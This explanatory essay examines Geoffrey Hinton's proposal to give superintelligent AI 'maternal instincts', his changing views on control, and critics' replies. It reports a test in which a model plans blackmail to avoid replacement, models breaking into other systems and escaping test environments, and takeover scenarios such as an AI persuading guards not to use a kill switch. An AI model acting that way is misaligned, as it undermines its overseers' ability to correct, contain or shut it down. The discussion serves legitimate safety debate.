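# Geoffrey Hinton's "maternal instincts" proposal for superintelligent AI

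## What did Hinton propose, and how is it meant to work?

Geoffrey Hinton's "maternal instincts" proposal addresses how people could live safely with AI systems much more intelligent than they are. Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, presented it on 12 August 2025 in a keynote at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He argued that people will not be able to keep such systems under their command, and that developers should instead build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby and puts their welfare above its own.

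Hinton's views carry weight because he helped to create the technology. Today's chatbots run on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. In 1986 he co-wrote a much-cited paper on networks with several layers, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for discoveries "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Queen's University, *Living with Alien Beings*, 2026). He worked half-time at Google from 2013 to 2023. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, links his departure to worry about misuse of the technology, but Hinton told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and timed his exit so that he could speak freely about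 AI taking control.

Hinton's proposal concerns superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would only match people across the full range of such tasks, but news reports of his talk often use the two terms interchangeably. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a third-party summary, he said in a lecture in Hobart, Australia, that a superintelligence would beat a person in a debate on anything, and that the gap between the two would be at least as wide as the gap between an adult and a three-year-old.

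He expects a gap of that size because of how digital systems learn. Developers can run thousands of copies of one network, let each copy learn from a different part of the internet, and then average the changes, so every copy gains what the others learned. In Hobart, he estimated that two copies can exchange about a billion bits this way, while a spoken sentence carries about 100.

### The talk at Ai4

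Hinton spent much of the keynote arguing against a view he attributed to "tech bros", that people must somehow stay stronger than the machines. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes him summarizing that view as, "We've got to be dominant, and they've got to be submissive." He said this would not work because much smarter systems would find ways around any restraint. Egan's CNN article, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reports his comparison that a future AI might control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy.

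"We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," Hinton told the conference. In his view, developers are making "beings" but have so far thought only about their intelligence, not their other traits. He saw no good outcome without a caring AI, and said that a superintelligence that did not act as a parent to him would end up replacing him.

Hinton took it for granted that the technology is coming. He said a law banning companies from developing AI would never take effect, because AI has too many good uses, above all in medicine. He saw more point in rules to stop terrorists from creating viruses. He called five to 20 years a "reasonable bet" for the arrival of AGI, though he had once thought 30 to 50. More than a year later, on 27 October 2026, the headline of Kronen Zeitung's *KI-Pionier* (2026) put superintelligence "only 10 years away". Such dates deserve little trust by Hinton's own standard.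 He compared forecasting AI to driving at night in fog, when a car's tail lights are clear at 100 yards but invisible at 200. He told Zhao that we can see a year or two ahead, but that five years is too far and ten "much too far".

Hinton said he did not know how to build maternal instincts into an AI technically, only that researchers had to work on it, according to Egan and to Shibu (2025) in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*. His Las Vegas talk therefore offered a goal for research and a reason to prefer it, but no method. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disputed the goal at the same conference a day later. Hinton's reason is easier to follow in the interview with Zhao, who chairs the media group TMTPost and published the transcript on 30 December 2025.

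### Why an AI agent would look for control

Hinton starts with AI agents, which take actions to achieve a goal instead of only answering questions. In his examples, an agent might buy things with its owner's credit card or work out the best holiday by talking with another agent. To do this flexibly, it must be able to set itself subgoals, which are goals that help it reach another goal. For example, someone who wants to get to America first has to get to an airport.

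A few subgoals help with almost any task. An agent cannot finish a task if it no longer exists, so an intelligent agent will work out that it should keep running even if nobody gave it that goal. At Ai4, Hinton paired this with a second subgoal, "to get more control". He had explained earlier, in remarks published by MIT Sloan, that control is useful because it helps to achieve other goals. Neither subgoal requires an AI to fear death or enjoy power. AI lacks the human drives to eat, find shelter and survive, but on Hinton's account it does not need them. An agent given the task of booking a holiday has reason enough to avoid being switched off before the booking goes through.

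As evidence, Hinton cites a test in which researchers placed a model in a simulated company. The model learned from fake emails that it might be replaced and that the engineer concerned was having an affair. It then came up with a plan to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair if the engineer tried to replace it. Hinton was already citing behaviour of this kind in July 2025, in a public interview that Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises, and he has continued to use the test in his lectures. He is impressed that the model invented the plan by itself. That is a fair point, though the researchers had supplied both the threat of replacement and the information it used for blackmail. The test shows that a model well short of superintelligence can resort to blackmail to stay in operation, but it gives little idea of how often a model would do so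 in ordinary use.

An incident also occurred outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI models acted more or less on their own in a hacking attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to a news agency's report of Hinton's lecture in Vienna (News.at, *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, 2026). The incident bears more on whether agents can escape their makers' control than on whether they do so to survive.

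### Why he gives up on the off switch

Hinton argues that a kill switch would not be enough, because a superintelligent AI would persuade whoever guarded it not to use it. He mentioned Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as someone who had said that people could always have such a switch. AIs are already almost as good as people at persuasion, Hinton told Zhao, and a much smarter one would be much better. It would tell the guard that without the AI the electricity would fail and the world would starve. Cutting the AI off from every network would not help if it could still talk to someone. Hinton's example was the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Donald Trump did not go into the building, and in Hinton's telling he only had to talk to get others to do it.

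Hinton is also doubtful about alignment, the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people want or what is good for them, at least when its advocates speak as if everyone wanted the same things. Some people think bombing a city district to kill one terrorist is justified, and others call it a war crime. He said that asking an AI to align with both is like asking someone to draw a line parallel to two lines at right angles to each other. A mother's care does not obviously solve this problem, since a mother of two quarrelling children still has to decide between them. But developers would be trying to make the AI care about the people who disagree, rather than giving it a list of agreed values.

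If people can't overpower a superintelligence or count on switching it off, they are left with trying to shape its motives. Hinton told Zhao that it will be able to take over if it wants to, so "We have to make it so it doesn't want to." In Hobart he made the same argument by comparing AI to a tiger cub, which is cute now but will grow up. The owner can get rid of the cub, but people won't give up AI because it is too useful in health care and education. Keeping the tiger drugged is unreliable. The remaining option is to find out how to raise a tiger that doesn't want to kill anyone.

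### The baby and the mother

Hinton then looks for a case in which a much less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one. The only one he knows of is a baby and its mother. He says the baby has this control because a great deal of evolution went into the relationship. In his account, a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares what happens to it. At Ai4 he added that social pressure also pushes mothers to look after their babies.

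"Control" has an unusual sense here. A baby cannot make its mother obey. She feeds it because its distress matters to her. All the power to decide is hers, and the baby is safe only because of what she wants. Hinton told Zhao that the heads of the big technology companies will dislike the model because "we're the babies" in it. They picture themselves as the captain in *Star Trek*, who says "make it so" and takes the credit while a brilliant assistant does the work. In the Hobart lecture, Hinton argued that this arrangement could not last because a superintelligent assistant would soon notice that everything ran better without the boss.

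Hinton has unconditional care in mind. He pointed out that mothers want the best for a disabled child who will never be as clever as they are, and an AI would have to see all of humanity in a similar way. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes one of his slides from a Toronto conference in April 2026, which referred to people realising "their full but rather limited potential". An AI that left people alone would meet the demand not to take over, but it would not care for them as a mother does.

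A superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own code, including any values its makers had put there. Hinton's answer is value preservation, meaning that a system will be unwilling to change its values if the change would be bad by its current values. He says most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts and stop minding when babies cry, because they can see that the baby would suffer. Similarly, an AI that cares about people would foresee that a version of itself without that care might harm them, so it would leave that part of its code alone. The protection comes from the AI's own judgement, so people would not have to build a safeguard that something smarter than them could not break.

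By the same reasoning, an AI that did not care about people would have little reason to start caring, so developers have to build in the instinct before the system can resist correction. Hinton told Zhao that developers "could still do that", but they would first have to see the problem differently.

Hinton's wording on how reliable this would be has varied. At Ai4 he said that "most of them" would keep the maternal instinct, conceding that some AI mothers might not. He argues that only another superintelligence could control a rogue one, so the caring AIs would have to keep the bad ones in check. People could not do it, for the same reasons they could not control the caring AIs. This step requires more than one caring AI, and it assumes that they will be strong enough and willing enough to win. In the interview, Hinton said they will "maybe keep control".

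### Institutes that share the method and keep the models secret

Since nobody knows how to produce the instinct, Hinton wants governments to fund the search and share what they find. Each country would have a research institute with access to that country's most capable AI. The institute would test techniques for making an AI not want to take control and check whether they still worked on that system. It would report the results to the other institutes without having to reveal how the system itself worked.

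The scheme depends on the technical assumption that making an AI benevolent is "more or less independent" of making it smarter. If Hinton is right, a government can share what it knows about making AI benevolent without losing ground in the race to make it smarter. But if a technique for instilling care also made models more capable, governments would have a motive to keep it secret. Hinton has said he believes the work on benevolence and intelligence is largely separate, without citing an experiment to support this.

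Hinton expects governments to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover, because all of them would lose by it. He expects no such help on most other dangers from AI, because their interests conflict. They use cyberattacks, fake videos and autonomous weapons against each other. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), again a third party's summary, he gave two examples in a lecture at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, on 29 January 2026. The Chinese Communist Party and Trump both want to stay in charge, and neither would if AI took over. If China found a way to prevent a takeover, it would tell the Americans at once, because it would not want an AI to seize power in America either. He cites the Cold War as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent a nuclear war despite loathing each other.

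Despite this shared interest, Hinton told Zhao that he did not expect the United States to take part while Trump was in power. He said European countries, Singapore and South Korea could begin, with China as perhaps a very important partner, and the United States might join later. In Hobart he named the British and Canadian science ministers and Barack Obama as supporters of the idea. He also complained there that about 99% of AI research goes into making systems smarter and 1% into making them safer, with philanthropic billionaires funding much of that 1%. He would like the shares to be closer to equal.

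### What he added and hedged in 2026

Hinton has kept giving versions of the talk, and his basic argument has hardly changed. MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) reported that he again proposed reframing the problem of coexisting with superintelligence at MIT in May 2026. He has been only modestly confident in his answer throughout. He told Zhao that he had held the view for only a few months and had not read all the literature on it, though he was "quite hopeful". He said of the future of AI in general that everyone was guessing, and that people who were sure of either a good or a bad ending were crazy. At Queen's, according to the summary, he conceded that his proposal "is not very good". In Toronto three months later, he called it "the best I can do here, so far".

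Hinton's Vienna Gödel Lecture of 23 October 2026 was titled "Is AI Like Us and Will It Like Us?", and TU Wien's *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) promised the same reframing. In it, he said more about the question he could not answer in Las Vegas. News.at reported his view that developers should put a lot of energy into training AI to care more about people's well-being than about its other goals, and should work about as hard at making it kinder as at making it smarter. He wanted them to begin with the data. Companies currently train a model on everything, so it can take on many personalities, including a psychopath's. They then try to suppress the bad tendencies with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of its answers steer the model. Hinton likened this to putting nice paint on a rusty car. He wanted developers to show an AI no bad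 behaviour until it had learned enough about good behaviour to recognise the difference.

Hinton gave an earlier version of this idea in the Zhao interview, where he said that he would not teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. He called careful selection of data an important technique, but one that was "not going to solve the whole problem". In Vienna he went further by saying what should come first in training, though his remarks still fall short of a method. Choosing the order of the training material could plausibly give a model a sense of right and wrong, but it is less clear how it would make a system put people before itself, as the comparison with a mother requires.

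Much of the lecture was about how similar AI systems and people are. Hinton does not rule out that chatbots have subjective experiences, and he speaks of agents as intelligent beings with whom people will share the planet. The maternal argument does not require AI systems to have such experiences, because it is about what an AI would choose to do.

He also said that getting companies to train their models this way would take either large technology firms with very principled leadership, possibly Anthropic, or state regulation. Although he has given up on controlling a superintelligence, he still wants control over the companies that build it. He favoured an authority that could keep dangerous chatbots from the public, wherever they came from, much as regulators decide which medicines to approve.

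## How far did Hinton move from his earlier views on control?

Hinton's views on AI changed most in 2023, when he began to warn that it might take over. His maternal proposal was a smaller change. For two years he had doubted that people could restrain a superintelligence and had hoped that it might care about them instead. In the summer of 2025 he settled on a mother's care for her child as his model of how that could work, and he became more hopeful. Meanwhile, he kept asking governments for tighter control over the companies that build AI, which is separate from people's control over the AI itself.

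### The warnings of 2023

In 2018 Hinton told an interviewer that future AI systems would know a lot about what their users were likely to want, but said, "it's not going to replace you." Fortune (2025) reported that at Ai4 seven years later he said of superintelligence, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

In an interview with Steven Bartlett for the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* on 16 June 2025, two months before Ai4, Hinton said he was "quite slow to understand some of the risks" (transcript on The Singju Post). He said other people had recognised 20 years earlier that AI might become smarter than its makers, but neural networks were then so poor at vision and language that the worry seemed silly to him. He changed his mind when he realised how much faster digital systems can share what they learn than people can.

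In March 2023 he told the American broadcaster CBS that "we have to think hard about how to control" AI systems able to improve themselves, which by itself suggests that people could keep control if they worked at it. His other statements that year were less confident. Fortune (2023) reports that in October he told *60 Minutes* that he saw no path that guaranteed safety and was unsure whether people could stop AI from wanting to take over. He was already thinking about what an AI would want as well as how to restrain it.

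On 30 May 2023 Hinton signed the Statement on AI Risk, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, which lists him first among the signatories. The one-sentence statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His signature is weak evidence of his view on control, because the statement does not mention a method and could have been signed by people who wanted to keep AI submissive or by people who wanted to make it caring.

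In the University of Toronto's 2023 film *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton says that people may be able to keep smarter AI systems benevolent and "caring much more about people than they care about themselves". He adds, "But maybe not." This is very nearly the goal he presented in Las Vegas two years later. He did not yet have an argument that it was achievable, or an example of a powerful being that behaved this way towards a weaker one, and he remarked that people don't.

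### When the mother and baby came in

For a time, Hinton supported his argument by saying that he knew of no "more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things". The writer Ian Leslie quotes him in a post on the newsletter *The Ruffian* that seems to date from 2023. Leslie thought Hinton was relying too much on a loose idea of intelligence.

By December 2024 Hinton had found an exception. He told BBC radio that a less intelligent being very rarely controls a more intelligent one, and that a mother and her baby was about the only example he knew, because evolution had put so much work into letting the baby control the mother. He used this example at least seven months before the Las Vegas proposal, but to show how unusual such control is. He was not yet recommending it as a design for AI.

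In the June 2025 interview, Hinton moved closer to a recommendation. He told Bartlett that a superintelligence would have so many ways to get rid of people that speculating about them was pointless. "What you have to do is prevent it ever wanting to," he said, and he called for research on that. Bartlett compared himself to his French bulldog, which would have to find a way to keep its owner from wiping it out. Hinton answered that there is one example of this, mothers and babies. When Bartlett objected that not all mothers give in to their babies' cries, Hinton agreed and said that in those cases the baby is not in control and "bad things happen".

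He also told Bartlett that AI is like a tiger cub that must never want to kill its owner. He had made the same comparison in a CBS interview that April, as *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reported. So by June he had nearly all of the Ai4 argument. He thought that restraint would fail and that people should work on an AI's motives, and he was already using the mother as his precedent.

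### From the assistant to the mother

One part of the June interview does not fit what Hinton said in August. Bartlett asked how life with superintelligence could go well, and Hinton described "the nice scenario", in which a company has a very dumb chief executive, probably the son of the last one, and a very smart executive assistant. He suggests what the company should do, and she makes it all work. He feels great and doesn't realize he is not really in control, although Hinton allowed that "in some sense" he is. In the bad scenario, she wonders why they need him.

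At Ai4 Hinton told developers to build mothers instead of assistants, and he later argued that a superintelligent assistant would soon want to get rid of the boss. He gave up the assistant, his own earlier picture of a good outcome, because of a danger he had already noted in June. An assistant has no reason to keep an incompetent boss once she can manage without him, whereas a mother has a reason to keep her baby even if the baby isn't useful to her. This is the clearest change in his thinking, and it happened between mid-June and mid-August 2025. That timing fits what he told Zhao at the end of the year, that he had held the maternal view for only a few months, even though he had known the example for longer.

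He also became more hopeful. In June he said that making AI safe "might be hopeless", but that it would be crazy for people to go extinct because they couldn't be bothered to try. Late in 2025 he said that for a while he hadn't been able to see any good scenario, but that now he could.

"A new hope" describes this change better than "a reversal". Hinton had held the goal for two years, and in 2025 he gained a reason to think that something like it had happened before. A reversal would mean he had once believed that people could dominate a superintelligence, and the nearest he came to saying so was his remark about control in March 2023.

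It is harder to tell how much the hope matters to him, because it has not shown up in his estimates of the danger. He first put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10%, without giving a date. In December 2024 he changed this to 10% to 20% within three decades. He gave Bartlett the same range in June 2025 and said it was "just gut". He placed himself between his former colleague Yann LeCun, who according to Hinton expects people to always stay in control, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

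Hinton was still defending the range in October 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called it "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the *Guardian* nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing. If the maternal model had greatly reassured him, his estimate would probably be lower. But faster progress in AI may have offset the reassurance, or a gut estimate this wide could hide a fair amount of change in his views.

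### Control over the companies

Hinton supported regulating developers throughout the period. In August 2024 he wrote in favour of SB 1047, a California bill, with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. The bill would have required companies to assess the risks of any model that cost more than $100 million to train before releasing it. The four called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. That December Hinton said that only government regulation could force big companies to do more safety research.

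Hinton told Bartlett that companies have a legal duty to pursue profit, so governments need rules under which a company can make money only by doing things that are good for people in general. He was glad that the European Union had some rules, but complained that they exempt military uses of AI. He said the world really needed a working world government run by "intelligent, thoughtful people".

None of this requires anyone to control a superintelligence. While a company's systems are still weaker than people, officials can inspect the company, fine it or forbid it to sell a product. On Hinton's account, regulation is useful mainly before superintelligence arrives, because developers have to work out by then how to make it care.

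His position on stopping the technology is less consistent. He told Bartlett he did not believe anyone would slow AI down, because companies and countries were competing and China would not slow down if the United States did. At Ai4 in August 2025 he said there would be no rule against developing AI. But on 22 October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 signatures. A month earlier he had also backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* describes as a request that governments agree on binding limits.

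He can hold both positions, because at Ai4 he was predicting what governments would do about AI in general, whereas the October statement is about what its signatories want done about superintelligence. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described the statement as covering AGI, which would make it much broader. The prohibition is also conditional. According to The Decoder, Russell, another signatory, denied that it was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Still, the competition that made Hinton doubt a general ban also exists for superintelligence, and it is probably stronger there because the prize is larger.

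At the next Ai4, in August 2026, he compared regulation to a steering wheel. He repeated the comparison on 6 October in the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, where, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language account, *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said regulation should steer the car as well as brake it. He wanted developers to prove that an advanced model is safe before release, much like the medicine-style approval he favoured in Vienna later that month. He had heard this idea discussed in September at a closed briefing for US senators, which made him slightly more optimistic about politics, although he noted that the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI. He warned that governments might have only a year or two to prepare if AI begins to speed up the building of its own successors.

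On the same podcast he rejected the choice between racing ahead and stopping completely. He gave an A to "Pace the Frontier", a plan from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and an A+ to Amodei's courage in proposing it. By November he sounded more impatient. Kennedy (2026) puts him firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, an article based on an interview for Channel 4 News. He was not convinced by Anthropic's argument that it should carry on in case China gets there first. A year and a half earlier he had said that a slowdown would not happen, and the fact that he now wants one does not mean he expects it.

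### Do the texts he signed assume that people stay in charge?

Some of the wording Hinton has endorsed is hard to reconcile with his claim that dominance cannot work, especially that of the superintelligence statement. Particle News summarises its conditions as controlled, secure methods and public support, and the statement requires broad scientific agreement that development will proceed safely and controllably. If "controllably" means that people could overrule a superintelligence, Hinton has signed up to a permanent ban, because he thinks that condition is impossible to meet. If it only means that developers know what they are making and can predict how it will treat people, a reliably caring AI might qualify. The second reading fits his argument better, but I doubt most signatories had in mind the kind of control a baby has over its mother.

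A similar difficulty arises with a letter of September 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes its warning that "loss of human control or malicious use" of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Its signatories wanted countries to set up AI safety authorities and, in the long term, an international body. The letter appears to be the statement from a meeting in Venice that the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Hinton as having signed. Under his later proposal, people lose control in the ordinary sense but survive because the AI cares about them. The letter does not allow for a loss of control that ends well. But hundreds of people sometimes have to agree on texts like these, so an awkward phrase is weak evidence of what any one of them believes.

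Of Hinton's apparent contradictions on control, the containment letter of 13 October 2026 is the easiest to reconcile, though it looks like the plainest. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models able to carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They did not think voluntary promises were enough. A month earlier, six large companies had signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement.

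The scientists were reacting to the attack on Hugging Face and to later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google that their own models had also broken into other organisations' systems. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) quotes the letter's recommendation that developers disconnect such models from the internet "in the short term". Hinton objects to containment because he thinks a superintelligence would talk its way out, even with no network connection. Present models may not be able to do that, so containment is worth having while it still works. But he does not expect it to work for long. He told the *Guardian*, in the interview published that day, "We only have a couple of years to adapt."

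A remark on the October podcast is harder to fit with the maternal model. The host asked why people shouldn't let AI regulate AI. According to Huxiu, Hinton said that AI could help to test and monitor other systems, but that people should not hand over final judgements about values or the power to govern. Yet in his maternal model the mother makes the decisions, and caring AIs would have to restrain the dangerous ones because people couldn't. He may have been talking about the next few years, when people can still decide. Huxiu also mixes his words with its writer's commentary, so his exact remark is uncertain. The more important difficulty is that Hinton wants people in charge for now, expects them not to be later, and has been vague about how the change would happen.

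### What he regrets

When he left Google in 2023, Hinton said that a part of him regretted his life's work. Two years later he told Bartlett that he was sad about where AI might lead but did not feel "particularly guilty", because nobody working on it 40 years ago knew it would develop so fast. At Ai4 that August he said he wished he had thought about safety as well as about getting AI to work. In the same talk he accused the industry of thinking only about intelligence, a mistake that by his own account he had made for most of his career.

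Hinton's regret had widened by November 2026, when TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* quoted him in its headline as saying that people might have been better off "never developing it". That month he told Kennedy there was a "significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity. He thought people could still do a lot to prevent it, but said they were working far too little on how to "share the planet" with a superintelligence.

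## What did the critics object to, and can the proposal answer them?

Fei-Fei Li objected a day after Hinton's keynote, at the same conference. Li, an old friend of Hinton's, created ImageNet, an image database that helped start the AI boom of the 2010s. She told CNN that maternal AI was "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency". Egan reports that she said nobody should have to, or choose to, give up their dignity just because a tool is powerful. She said she was speaking "as a mother, as an educator and as an inventor".

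### Would people still run their own lives?

Hinton's wording illustrates Li's worry. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes him as saying that "an assistant is someone you can fire", whereas "you can't fire your mother". He meant this as an advantage of the mother, presumably because he thinks any power to fire a superintelligence would be an illusion. But people who can't dismiss the AI that looks after them have to rely on its judgement permanently.

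How much control people would keep over their lives depends on what the AI wanted for them. A mother decides when her baby eats and sleeps because the baby can't. Parents of grown children often have more money and experience than their children, but still let them make their own mistakes in work and marriage. Hinton's nearest answer to Li is his Toronto slide, which BetaKit reports described a maternal AI that wants people "to be happy" and to realise their limited potential. People could be happy while the AI made every important decision for them, but they would not be realising much of their potential, though the AI would still judge how limited that potential is.

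The comparison also leaves out growing up. Parents hand over decisions as a child becomes able to make them, but people would never catch up with a superintelligence, so it would have no obvious point at which to hand anything over. Even if it left most decisions to people, republican political philosophers would not consider them free, because it could still interfere at any time. They make the same argument about a slave whose master never interferes.

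Hinton's premises allow a reply to the objection about lost freedom. Any superintelligence could overrule people whenever it liked, whether or not it cared about them, so a caring one would leave them no less freedom than an indifferent one. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer an indifferent superintelligence, but it does give a reason not to build one at all, which is what the statement Hinton signed in October 2025 asked for.

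Li does not seem to accept that AI will become a being of this kind. Late in 2025 she and Hinton shared a stage in Toronto, where he again proposed a maternal AI. The University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* reports that she stressed people's shared responsibility for the future and said they should ask what they can do with AI instead of what they are afraid of. The two met again in the Ai4 keynote of August 2026, this time with Andrew Ng, a former head of the research group Google Brain. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Li said there, "AI is a tool," and wanted "science, not science fiction" in the debate. She also said that fearful talk about AI and jobs makes matters worse by taking away people's agency.

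Ng rejected the idea that generative AI is "a separate species that could take over the world". He accepted that the technology carries real cybersecurity risks but thought hype distorted them. He also accused leading AI companies of spreading fear to get laws against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hinton acknowledged that money affects what companies say about the danger, but answered that people still had a lot to worry about. He pointed to models that had recently escaped the closed environments where companies were testing them.

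Ng's forecast matters more than his point about motives, since a company can profit from a warning that is true. He argued that people have more context than AI, gained from decades of conversation and from knowing their own businesses, and he saw no plausible way for AI to close that gap "for many decades". Hinton told the same audience that AI would be smarter than people at everything in "the next few to 20 years", and "probably less", according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*.

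Ng's forecast looks too confident. A business can give an AI much of the context he describes by sharing its records and letting it listen to meetings. Knowing a firm's history also makes someone a useful adviser, but it doesn't give them control over a much better strategist. If Ng is still right, nobody will need an AI mother for a long time. But if Hinton is right, people who share Li's aim still have to explain how humans would keep their agency alongside a far more capable AI, because calling it a tool doesn't explain that.

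### A partner, or an obedient machine with empathy?

Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI and now runs the alignment start-up Softmax, accepted more of Hinton's diagnosis. He told the 2025 conference that he was not surprised that AI systems had tried blackmail or got around orders to shut down, and that this was "not going to stop happening". But he thought it was smarter to build collaborative relationships between people and AI than to try to instil human values in AI.

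Collaboration appeals to anyone who shares Li's concern, because both partners have a say. But it usually lasts because each partner has something the other needs. Hinton's argument against the AI assistant therefore applies to a partner too, although he did not direct it at Shear. Once the AI could do everything better alone, it would need another reason to keep consulting people. If that reason was that it valued them, it would already have much of what Hinton is asking for. Shear may be closer to describing how an AI could come to care about people than to offering an alternative to care.

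Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented himself as an ally. He wrote on LinkedIn that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of LeCun's own idea, objective-driven AI. In LeCun's design, engineers build the system so that it can only take actions that serve the objectives people give it, and only within guardrails. A TechSpot article by midian182 reports that LeCun agreed with Hinton and that he considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy.

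So LeCun does ask for both, and Hinton told the conference that submission would fail. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives the same pair and some of the many low-level rules LeCun also wants. One is that a robot should not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compares all of these to the drives that evolution gave animals, including parental instincts to protect their young and sometimes defer to them.

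Hinton and LeCun agree more that safety should come from the AI's own goals than they do about what those goals should be. Hinton's argument against dominance applies mostly to outside restraints, which a smarter system would get around. LeCun wants submission to be one of the system's goals. His AI would not look for a way around its guardrails, for the same reason that the mother in Hinton's analogy does not look for a way to stop caring when her baby cries.

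Hinton argues that a caring AI would stay caring because it would want to preserve its values. But an AI that wanted above all to obey people would have a similar reason to stay obedient. Value preservation applies to whatever values developers manage to put in first, so it is not a reason to choose care over submission.

A stronger reason to prefer care is that an obedient superintelligence would serve whoever gives the orders, even a dictator, whereas a caring one would refuse to help the dictator. LeCun's empathy guardrail should prevent the worst of this, but engineers would have to decide whether empathy or submission takes priority when someone orders the AI to harm someone else. If submission does, empathy does little good in the cases where people most need it. If empathy does, the AI will sometimes overrule people, which makes LeCun's proposal much closer to Hinton's. Combining the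 two would still be useful, because an AI that had learned a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people would do less damage if it also wanted to stop when they told it to.

### Does safety need feelings?

In the article "Could AI Have Maternal Instincts?", the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal care in humans depends on bodily mechanisms that computers lack. He would rather rely on regulation. Boran agrees with him, and lists chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms among what computers lack. She concludes that a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how it behaved once its incentives changed.

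Hinton leaves himself open to this objection when he explains why mothers look after babies, because he mentions hormones and the unbearable sound of crying. If a mother's care depends on these, a program with no body has no obvious equivalent, and the example of mothers is weaker evidence that anyone could build an AI with maternal instincts.

An AI without feelings would not necessarily be unsafe. Hinton's argument about danger never depended on feelings, because an agent can try to stay in operation without fearing death. If a goal with no feeling behind it can make an AI dangerous, such a goal could also make one safe, as long as it really governs what the AI does. Patients are better off with a nurse who is too tired one night to feel anything for them but still reliably does what is best for them than with an actor who only plays a caring nurse on film.

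"Simulated care" could describe either of these, but only the actor is a threat. Feelings do seem to help keep people's behaviour steady. A mother facing a problem nobody prepared her for is distressed until she solves it, and that distress keeps her trying. An AI would need something with the same effect in situations its developers had not foreseen. Thagard's point about biology is a reason to doubt that this will be easy, but it does not show that it requires a body.

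Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, a reply to both men, makes a more worrying argument. It agrees with Thagard that AI cannot have emotional intelligence, but denies that biochemistry is the only obstacle. One of its reasons is that simulated emotion is "strategic". A system that shows concern because doing so gets results will presumably stop when it no longer does. This would be a serious problem for an AI that had learned to look caring to please its testers. But Hinton proposes an AI that wants people to do well for their own sake, so the objection applies more to a likely way of failing to build one than to the goal itself.

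Hinton would also dispute the idea that machines have no inner life. He told Zhao that he believes AI systems are already conscious, and that they deny it partly because they learned from people who have a mistaken theory of consciousness. His argument uses a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. An experimenter secretly puts a prism in front of the camera, so the chatbot points to the wrong place when it points at an object. When it learns about the prism, it says that the object was straight ahead but that it "had the subjective experience" of the object being off to one side. Hinton thinks the chatbot would be using those words exactly as people do. In his view, they describe how the world would have to be for the speaker's senses to be accurate, not pictures in an inner theatre.

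This example doesn't answer Thagard's objection, even for readers who accept it. The chatbot in the story is wrong about where an object is and can describe its mistake, but it can do that without caring about anything, let alone about what happens to a person. Hinton's best defence is the one that doesn't depend on feelings.

Thagard's preference for regulation is easier to accommodate because Hinton also wants regulation. But regulators would still need some idea of what a safe superintelligence would want, and the maternal proposal is an attempt to provide one.

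### What a mother's care is really like

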